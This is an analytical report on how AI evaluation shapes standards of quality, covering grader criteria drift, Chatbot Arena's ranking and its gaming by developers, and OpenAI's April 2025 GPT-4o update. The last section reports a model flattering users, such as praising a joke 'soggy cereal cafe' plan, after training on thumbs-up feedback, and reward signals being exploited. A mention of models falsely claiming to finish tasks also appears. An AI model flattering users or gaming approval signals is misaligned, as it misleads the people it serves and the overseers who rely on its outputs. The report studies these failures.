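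The case for capture is stronger for people who adopt someone else's measure. Smart and colleagues found that many papers relied on Anthropic's formula of "helpful, honest and harmless" or on its published comparisons, and that researchers rarely questioned whether the data reflected those values. Revel and colleagues noted that people had downloaded the comparisons about 108,000 times in one month of 2024. For these users, the definition of "helpful" came from outside, much of it from a small group of crowdworkers. Many users may have chosen the data only because it was free and made their results easy to compare with other people's. The download count doesn't measure how many also came to think of a helpful answer as one that those crowdworkers would have picked.

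## Graders who change their criteria as they grade

Raters may not have decided what they want when they start grading, but developers who train reward models usually treat raters' judgments as a record of what they want. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people grade a language model's output and found that their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers called criteria drift. People need criteria to grade, but they work out many of them by grading. A person whose criteria change may be learning what a good answer is, or may be getting used to whatever the model produces.

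### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen for developers who want to check a model's output automatically. The developer chooses criteria, some suggested by GPT-4, and GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each one. Some checks are short programs and others are instructions for a language model that acts as a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those grades, and a report card shows how closely they agree.

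The researchers used a Twitter post to recruit nine people who had built software with language models, and gave each up to 40 minutes with the tool. They supplied a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. They instructed it to choose only entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia and not to extract hashtags.

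Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

The instructions left a question about hashtags unsettled. The model sometimes copied a tag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote "Nike" without the symbol. One participant stopped to reconsider whether the second version was acceptable and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another decided that a name taken from a hashtag should not appear at all, while a third wanted to keep the name and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave the second and third participants the same check, which only looked for the symbol, so it matched only the third participant's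 grades.

Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. But one participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, without believing it was bad. A developer who used those grades to test a model would be applying a rule that the grader no longer believed in. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues think the low ratings came mainly from people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

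The study is good evidence that criteria can change within an hour, but it can't show how often this happens. The participants had volunteered in response to a post about this problem, they were grading output for someone else's task, and nothing depended on their grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw. They compare graders to judges in court, who keep refining a legal standard as new cases arrive. They may be right, but participants had little time to repeat the process, so the study did not test this.

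Some designers of later tools assume that graders' criteria will drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool based on the idea that people discover their criteria by reading outputs. Attune looks for criteria that outputs with the same score share and that distinguish them from outputs with other scores. This could help graders put their habits, including bad ones, into words.

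### Criteria written before and after reading the answers

Most of EvalGen's users had looked over the outputs before they chose any criteria, so nobody knows what criteria they would have written without seeing them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria both before and after participants saw outputs. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had once gone to a dietitian or tutor for help. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three chatbots' answers to each request and added or revised criteria.

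The table gives the average number of criteria per person on some of the topics in nutrition.

| Topic of the criteria | Dietitians, before reading answers | Dietitians, added or revised afterwards | Lay users, before reading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

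The dietitians may still have cared about follow-up questions, since their earlier criteria remained in place. But they started to write about presentation, which they had hardly considered before.

Some new criteria corrected faults. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a chatbot recommended them. Others turned a feature of the answers into a requirement. After reading an answer that opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say right away whether a food was ideal. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this was real drift and how much resembled overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of a general pattern. They recommend that experts set criteria before they see any output.

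The lay users' first lists suggest that the dietitians were not just copying the chatbots. Before reading any answers, the lay users wrote slightly more criteria about layout than the dietitians added later, and only one of the five had used a chatbot for nutrition advice. The dietitians may have noticed something their clients want. They also had about 15 extra minutes to think about each request, and no comparison group spent that time without reading answers, so they might have thought of some of the new criteria anyway.

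### Judging the same idea twice

If a grader later gives the same item a different grade, the grader's standard may have changed, or the difference may just be noise in their judgment. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas, six generated by AI and one written by a person. Typically about three weeks later, the participants rated another six AI ideas and the same human-written one. They did not know that an idea would be repeated.

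Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so chance could explain the rise. Individual ratings changed much more than the average did. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

This result shows that ratings are unstable but not that they moved in a particular direction, so the title's claim that judgment "drifts" is stronger than the result supports. Zhang and colleagues also found that the relative importance participants gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. Unlike the chatbot user in the earlier example, who changed the weights on accuracy and pleasantness, the participants kept their weights and still gave the same idea different marks. A change in someone's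 grades is therefore weak evidence that their standard has changed.

Unstable ratings can still mislead developers. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to match the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. One idea was rated in both rounds, and the apparent improvement disappeared once they adjusted for the change in its ratings. But that idea's ratings were noisy and the adjustment relied on them alone, so it could have hidden a small real gain.

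Practice does not always make graders more careful. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant or the links did not work. They also confused criteria such as correctness and depth. In one case, Gemini correctly replied that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes in the field as if they answered the question, and none of the evaluators objected. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that judgments drifted between rounds, but the researchers changed the questions and evaluation forms each time, which could also explain the differences.

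### When a new standard is an improvement

Several philosophers have argued that people should expect to revise their goals as they pursue them. In the view Nguyen borrows, people test goals by living with them. Millgram's *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993) gives the example of Michelle, who looked after office plants and revived a nearly leafless tree to save her company the cost of a new one. She found this thrilling and decided her next job would involve caring for living things. She had gained a new goal and could say what was good about it.

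Millgram treats Michelle's pleasure as evidence that the work was worth doing, much as seeing milk in the fridge is evidence that there is milk. Her goal was to look after trees, not to get pleasure from looking after them. Like other evidence, pleasure can mislead, as it does for a drug addict. Millgram compares pursuing pleasure without asking whether it is a sign of anything worthwhile to seeking out persuasive strangers just to acquire convictions. Graders' enjoyment of a chatbot's answers can also mislead them, since developers may have trained the chatbot on what earlier graders liked.

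The philosopher John Dewey thought that people often can't say how much they value a goal until they have worked out how to reach it and what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a man who usually cares more about whether a suit is cheap and durable than whether it is stylish. When he needs a suit for job interviews, he may decide to give style more weight. He has a good reason to change his weights, and a rule that held him to the old ones would lead him to a worse choice. Dewey thought people should hold such judgments provisionally, act on them and see whether they value the results. They can't question all their values at once, though, because they need some to guide the revision, just as the man relies on his wish to get a job when he reconsiders style.

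A measure and the standard behind it can also improve each other. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes an example in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how hot or cold things felt. The instruments then helped show where touch is unreliable, since the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Victor Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, which counted against them. By then, people's idea of temperature depended heavily on thermometers, but they could still find that a thermometer was wrong.

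Agreement is a less reliable check on language models because they can share the same errors, as GPT-5 and Gemini did when Gehrmann asked them to judge summaries. What counts as a good answer to a question about diet also depends partly on what the reader needs, whereas temperature doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

### Telling learning from capture

Criteria drift may lead graders to accept a model's faults because they see them so often. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers also change their marking schemes as they discover which errors are common. A teacher who stops counting a question that most of the class got wrong may have realised that the wording was unclear, or may be covering up a topic that the class never learned. Similarly, a developer who relaxes a criterion to suit a model will see more outputs pass, even if the model has not improved.

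One way to tell the difference is to ask for a reason that does not mention the score or what the model usually produces. Michelle could give such a reason for her new interest in trees. The dietitian who ruled out certain diets could presumably say how they might harm a client. The participant who gave bad grades to stay consistent could not, because their only reason was the earlier grades. However, that participant's standard had not been captured, since they knew the outputs were acceptable and only the recorded grades were wrong.

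The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to judge, because Shankar and colleagues do not report the participants' reasons beyond what they had seen in the outputs. The original criterion may have been stricter than the task required, since the model's instructions asked for well-known entities, not proper nouns, and "climate change" is well known and has a Wikipedia page. But the participants may have relaxed the criterion only because the model kept failing.

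A plausible reason for changing a standard is not enough, since people can usually find one. An evaluator who is impressed by a long list of references, for example, can say that good answers cite their sources. So it also helps to ask whether the measure can still be wrong by the new standard, as it could by Regnault's. The participant who wanted names taken from hashtags removed entirely could see that EvalGen's check was inadequate, because it accepted "Nike" without the symbol. The participant had revised the criterion after grading several outputs but was still using it to judge the tool.

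Other participants came closer to letting the tool set the standard. When EvalGen could not find a good check for a criterion, they deleted the criterion without complaint. If they also stopped caring about what it measured, the report card would look better because it left out something they had once wanted. Some may have planned to check that quality by hand, and participants expressed interest in writing their own checks. The study does not report how they would have graded an output that failed a deleted criterion.

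A standard can also loosen a lot and still reject some outputs. Even the relaxed rule, for example, would reject an output made up mostly of common nouns. EvalGen's good and bad grades cannot show whether the two participants only lowered the pass mark or also changed their idea of quality. A researcher could find out by showing them two otherwise equally useful outputs, one containing only proper nouns and the other with a single exception. If they preferred the first, they had only lowered the pass mark. If they had no preference, their idea of quality had changed too, and their reasons would matter more.

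It would also help to know whether graders still endorse a new criterion after seeing work from outside the system. The dietitian who wanted answers to begin with a verdict could read advice that other dietitians had written for their clients. If the best advice began by asking about the client's habits, the dietitian might decide that the chatbot had only made an abrupt opening seem normal. Neither study made this comparison. Shankar and colleagues used one model's output, and Szymanski and colleagues showed people only chatbots' answers. The lay users' early interest in layout gives the dietitians' formatting criteria some outside support, but it does not show whether the dietitians would have kept those criteria after a wider comparison.

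The hashtag case looks most like learning. Two participants saw the same habit in the model and adopted opposite rules, so the outputs seem to have prompted them to consider the question without determining their answers. Neither seems to have had a settled view beforehand, but this does not rule out capture, because Nguyen's definition does not require one. It would be more worrying if nearly everyone had adopted the rule the model already followed.

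These questions don't clearly settle the case of someone whose taste has changed so much that outside examples now look wrong. A user who has lost interest in accuracy after months of flattery might read a human expert's careful answer, find it cold and sincerely prefer the chatbot's. The user could explain this preference without mentioning a score, and could still criticize a chatbot for not being friendly enough. A researcher who had recorded the user's original criteria and reasons could at least show them to the user and ask what was wrong with them.

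## Chatbot Arena and the public ranking of models

Graders who work for a developer usually grade in private. The best-known public grading of language models takes place on a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. By October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

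Outsiders act on the ranking, as they do on law school rankings, so developers have reasons to pursue a high rank whatever they think of the ranking itself. Plenty of evidence shows that they have done so, but much less shows that developers, buyers or voters have changed their idea of a good model.

### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made before the names appear count towards the ranking. A model's published rank therefore can't directly sway voters in the way that colleges' earlier ranks seem to have swayed the administrators who rated them.

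The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Here the formula scores whole models instead of single answers, on a scale borrowed from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

*R* is a model's rating. Leaving ties aside, a given gap in ratings corresponds to these shares of the vote:

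| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 55 points | 58% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The formula also lets the site compare models that voters have never compared directly. If model A is 100 points above model B, and B is 100 points above model C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 percent of the time. This works only if one scale of strength suits every kind of question, but a model that wins at coding may lose at travel advice.

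The gaps between the top models are small. Local AI Master, a buyer's guide, reported in June 2026 that about 55 points separated the first model from the fifth, so voters would prefer the fifth model's answer to the leader's about 42 percent of the time. A company can therefore truthfully claim first place even when most users would struggle to notice the difference.

### What voters reward

Voters like long answers with plenty of formatting. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, three of the site's researchers, asked in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low, "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". They responded with a method called style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, estimates how much those differences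 affect votes across all comparisons, and removes that effect from the ratings.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 percent of votes, a lead of about 70 points. A's answers are much longer, and the site's data show that a model with answers this much longer would get 55 percent of the votes against an otherwise equal model, a lead of about 35 points. Style control subtracts those 35 points, leaving A about 35 points ahead.

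When Li and colleagues applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction is imperfect because a longer answer may contain more useful information, and voters may prefer it for that reason. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, which raises a similar problem. But the researchers looked for a correction because the ranking did not match their experience of the models, so they still had a standard of quality separate from the ranking.

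Other research suggests that voters can favour presentation over accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that graders rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can climb rankings, including Chatbot Arena's, by exploiting a preference for lists, bold text and emojis.

Style is still not the main thing voters respond to. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses 241,768 comparisons made on the site in the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025 to estimate how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning a vote. Caoui then used these estimates to calculate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the surplus per user rose by 38 percent if people chose the best model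 for each question, and by 54 percent if they stayed with one company.

Improvements in intelligence accounted for 61 percent of this gain for the average user, 71 percent for coding and 68 percent for mathematics. Caoui measured intelligence by scores on standard tests, the ability to reason step by step before answering, and the amount of text a model could handle at once. For practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44 to 47 percent of the gain. Voters also liked upbeat answers and disliked tentative ones.

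Caoui's paper is a preliminary draft. He points out that the site attracts engineers and researchers, who may notice differences that other people would miss. His method also counts whatever voters choose as a benefit to them, so a confident but wrong answer counts as a gain if it wins a vote from someone who doesn't notice the error. The same would happen if voters had gradually come to care more about tone and less about accuracy.

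### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released a family of models called Llama 4. Meta's head of generative AI said that one of them, Maverick, offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version of Maverick that Meta released for the public to download was different from the experimental one.

On 8 April, the site published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals'. The site said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules. It then ranked the publicly available version. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that this version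 finished below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a post that put it in 32nd place.

Meta was trying to score well on Chatbot Arena, but its decision not to release the version that won the votes suggests that it still distinguished between the score and the product. If Meta's staff had come to believe that the best model is the one with the most votes, they would have had good reason to release that version, though they may have held it back for other reasons, such as cost. Some outsiders also judged quality separately from the votes. A commenter on the blog thezvi thought Maverick's winning answers were worth saving as examples of Chatbot Arena's flaws.

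### Private testing

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the site, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, of letting a few large companies game its ranking. They examined records of about two million comparisons involving 243 models and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions under false names and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models the site also ranks, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors.

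Picking the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two versions that Cohere considered about equally strong, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

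LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated that picking the best of 50 identical versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in.

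The site's reply is persuasive about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The site objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation they assumed. The effect can also be estimated from the margins of error in Cohere's test. These were about 20 points either way, so the luckiest of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. The site's lower figure of 11 points assumes more votes and therefore more precise ratings. But even that can matter when the top models are close together, and neighbouring models in the June 2026 top five were about 14 points apart on average.

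Luck alone usually doesn't explain the differences between versions of a model, and the two sides disagree about what this implies. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's technical note on the simulation, argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is true if votes are a good guide to quality. But if voters overrate long and cheerful answers, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick the one that benefits most from this bias, and new votes will not correct the error because new voters share the bias.

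Singh and colleagues also studied how much a model gains from the site's data. They trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of that data and tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
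| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model got much better at answering questions like those on the site, but no better at general knowledge. LMArena objected that a language model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers. The improvement could also be legitimate, since a model trained on the questions people ask should get better at answering them. But access to the data was very unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with publicly available weights shared less than a third.

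The site has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, requires a developer that wants an early score to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If a model was on the site before its release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions privately.

A company that picks the best of many private versions of a model is gaming a ranking, as law schools did when they gave temporary jobs to their unemployed graduates. The company can do this while believing that the votes measure only popularity, so the practice isn't evidence that anyone's idea of a good model has changed.

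### Looking for a changed standard

LMArena itself makes the strongest claim about its influence. It told users that their preferences had already affected how labs train their models, which models they release and what they try to improve next. The company sells evaluations to those labs, so it has an interest in saying this, but Caoui's data fit the claim. Between the two periods he studied, the average answer doubled in length, the number of bold passages rose from about 6 to 18, and the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12 to 18 percent. The tone of Anthropic's models changed little, so the trend did not hold for every developer. These changes show reactivity at most, because a company can make its models more cheerful to win votes, or to please customers, without thinking that cheerful answers are better.

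Release announcements are weak evidence for the same reason. Companies quote the ranking because journalists, investors and customers look at it. According to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, the ranking influences funding, launches and publicity, so a chief executive who privately distrusted the score would still have reason to announce it.

A textbook on RLHF published by Manning comes closer to describing a changed standard. It notes that Llama 3 did extremely well on the site, reportedly because it had a more fun personality, and argues that if RLHF only makes models more fun, "that is delivered value". Its reason is that people have always valued style, and new tellings of familiar stories become bestsellers. A reader could accept that argument without ever having seen the ranking, so the passage doesn't show that someone adjusted their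 idea of quality to fit what scores well, though that could have happened.

Some advice to buyers treats the ranking as the answer to which model is best. Local AI Master tells people who ask that question that "the honest answer is: check the Arena leaderboard". Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* tells readers who want to know which models are up or down to "look no further". Someone who follows this advice may be like a law school applicant who assumes that the top-ranked school is the best, or may just be in a hurry and have no way to test dozens of models. If the top model wrote poor legal summaries, a buyer who noticed and switched to another would still be using the ranking as a proxy for quality, while one who kept it and concluded that the summaries must be good would be much closer to application capture. Neither article shows which kind of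 buyer is more common.

The best case that measurement changed the standard of quality concerns AI research as a whole and predates Chatbot Arena. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace the history of benchmarking, the practice of scoring systems on shared test data. Until the late 1980s, they argue, AI researchers judged progress mainly through peer review and agreement on theory. After funding collapsed, the US government steered the field towards benchmarks. Benchmarking gave researchers a clear signal of progress and made it easier for newcomers to contribute, but Koch and Peterson think it also discouraged exploration and helped the field converge on ever larger deep learning models.

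This fits much of Nguyen's definition, since an outside body supplied a simplified expression of progress that came to dominate a group's decisions. But funders can also redirect a field without persuading anyone, by choosing whom to pay. Researchers who joined later may never have held the older standard, so they are hard to study for the same reason as applicants who grew up with law school rankings. An admittedly cynical commenter on a blog post by the computer scientist Reiter (2025) wrote more bluntly that researchers in language processing want numbers and don't much care whether the numbers predict usefulness.

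Voters' tastes could change too. Ratings are hidden during voting, but voters see answers from models that developers have tuned to please earlier voters, and they might get used to those answers. The public data can't show whether this has happened to any individual because, as Caoui notes, the 2025 records don't follow users from one session to the next. The site could run a rough test by showing current voters pairs of answers from 2024, with the models' names still hidden. If they chose the longer, more cheerful answer more often than the original voters did, tastes on the site would have shifted, though possibly because different people were visiting.

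### Rival measures

Many people criticise the ranking and want another, which they would have little reason to do if they had fully adopted it as their standard. Singh and colleagues, for example, accused developers of fitting their models to the site "rather than general model quality", which requires some other idea of quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models handle long tasks with real consequences.

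Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one competing ranking, in which people compare answers during their own conversations and the results are corrected for length, formatting and loading time. Such competition gives Arena less power to define "best", much as rival lists of business schools seem to have made outsiders more sceptical. But Scale's ranking also applies the Bradley-Terry formula to people's votes. Like Arena, it measures which answers people prefer rather than whether they are true, and it may miss some of the same things.

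Arena has started to measure other qualities. In October 2026 it added a preliminary ranking for alignment, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The ranking measures whether models take actions that users did not ask for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models placed near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. The article also reports that businesses are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their needs.

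People still propose new single measures of AI. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 2026), finance chief Sarah Friar suggests judging AI by "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". This combines four questions: how much useful work AI completes, what each successful task costs, how dependable the results are, and whether each dollar buys more work as use grows. Friar gives a formula only for the cost of a successful task, which divides the full cost of the work, including staff time and corrections, by the number of tasks that met the required standard.

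Suppose a law firm tries two models on 100 contract reviews each. The cheaper model costs $500 in fees and staff time and produces 50 usable reviews, so each usable review costs $10. The more expensive model costs $900 and produces 90, also at $10 each. OpenAI sells both expensive and cheap models, so it benefits when buyers look beyond the price of using a model. It is still fair to say they should, since a buyer who compared only fees might pick the cheaper model and overlook the cost of correcting its reviews.

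Unlike a public ranking, this measure lets the buyer define success. The law firm can require an explanation of every unusual clause, while another firm asks only for a summary. This avoids much of the poor fit that worries Nguyen, but makes the result sensitive to criteria drift. If the firm's lawyers get used to the cheaper model's reviews and start accepting 80 of them instead of 50, the cost of each success falls from $10 to $6.25 although the reviews are no better. The firm would notice only if it had kept some of the reviews it used to reject.

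## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in a trial had liked it, but some of the company's own testers had thought its behaviour was off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release because it flattered people. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the chatbot told one user, who was joking, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business.

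The flattery was an ordinary training failure, in which the model learned to win approval at the expense of good advice. The decision to release the model is a more likely example of value capture. OpenAI had already written down that it did not want a flattering model, but its managers relied on users' approval instead of that standard.

### How the training went wrong

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described how the company had trained the update. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several weighted reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they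 weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose there are only two signals. A candid reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
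|---|---|---|
| 0.20, before the update | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 0.35, after one change | 0.695 | 0.64 |
| 0.50, after two changes | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the candid reply still scores higher. With both changes, the flattering reply scores slightly higher, although the two replies' scores from the primary signal are unchanged. Heavy training on a score can make a model choose the slightly higher-scoring reply almost every time.

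In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) guesses that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He notes that people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT users who click these buttons are normally judging answers to their own prompts.

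OpenAI was already training on users' choices before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. The versions trained most heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but an unnamed version did far better than expected on Chatbot Arena. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

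Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even the models that had only learned to continue text deferred to claims in the user's prompt. Every model with further training dropped answers when the user objected, which the text-continuation models rarely did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that social forms of sycophancy, such as excessive validation, generally rose most when developers trained models to imitate example answers.

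Neither study tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI was explaining why one version flattered more than the previous one, so the findings do not contradict its account. But they suggest that removing the new signal would have left some flattery in place.

### The checks before release

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, and these users seemed to like the model. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said it "felt" slightly off.

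The A/B tests were not fully independent of the training. OpenAI says it uses them to look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model that had learned to flatter people into clicking thumbs-up would do well on such a test, so a good result could not show whether the answers had improved. The vibe checks were more independent because OpenAI asked testers to judge whether the model was helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's written principles.

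OpenAI says it had to choose between the good test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

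### Two accounts of the warning

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. By their account, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The managers released HH even though Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users in over-the-top language.

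The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true, since Slack discussions are not formal test results, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for a while. But the managers' decision is harder to excuse if they overrode a team that had named the problem than if they overrode a vague unease.

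OpenAI's report mentions usage patterns in a general list of what A/B tests measure, and explains the launch by saying that users liked the model. The Times gives usage more prominence, reporting that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025.

The rollback looks less complete in the Times's account. OpenAI says it returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". That version, called GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. On 22 April, two days before OpenAI began releasing HH, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users had complained too. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

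Both accounts have weaknesses. OpenAI benefits if readers attribute the launch to a gap in its measurements, and employees who had doubts may remember them as stronger than they were. But OpenAI's own admissions are enough to show that it had a warning and gave more weight to users' approval.

### Did approval become the standard?

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the version dated 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". When a user asks for criticism, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user shares a haiku that does not follow the traditional syllable pattern. OpenAI marks a warm reply as a violation because it praises the poem without mentioning this. Telling someone that a soggy cereal cafe has potential would clearly break the same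 rule.

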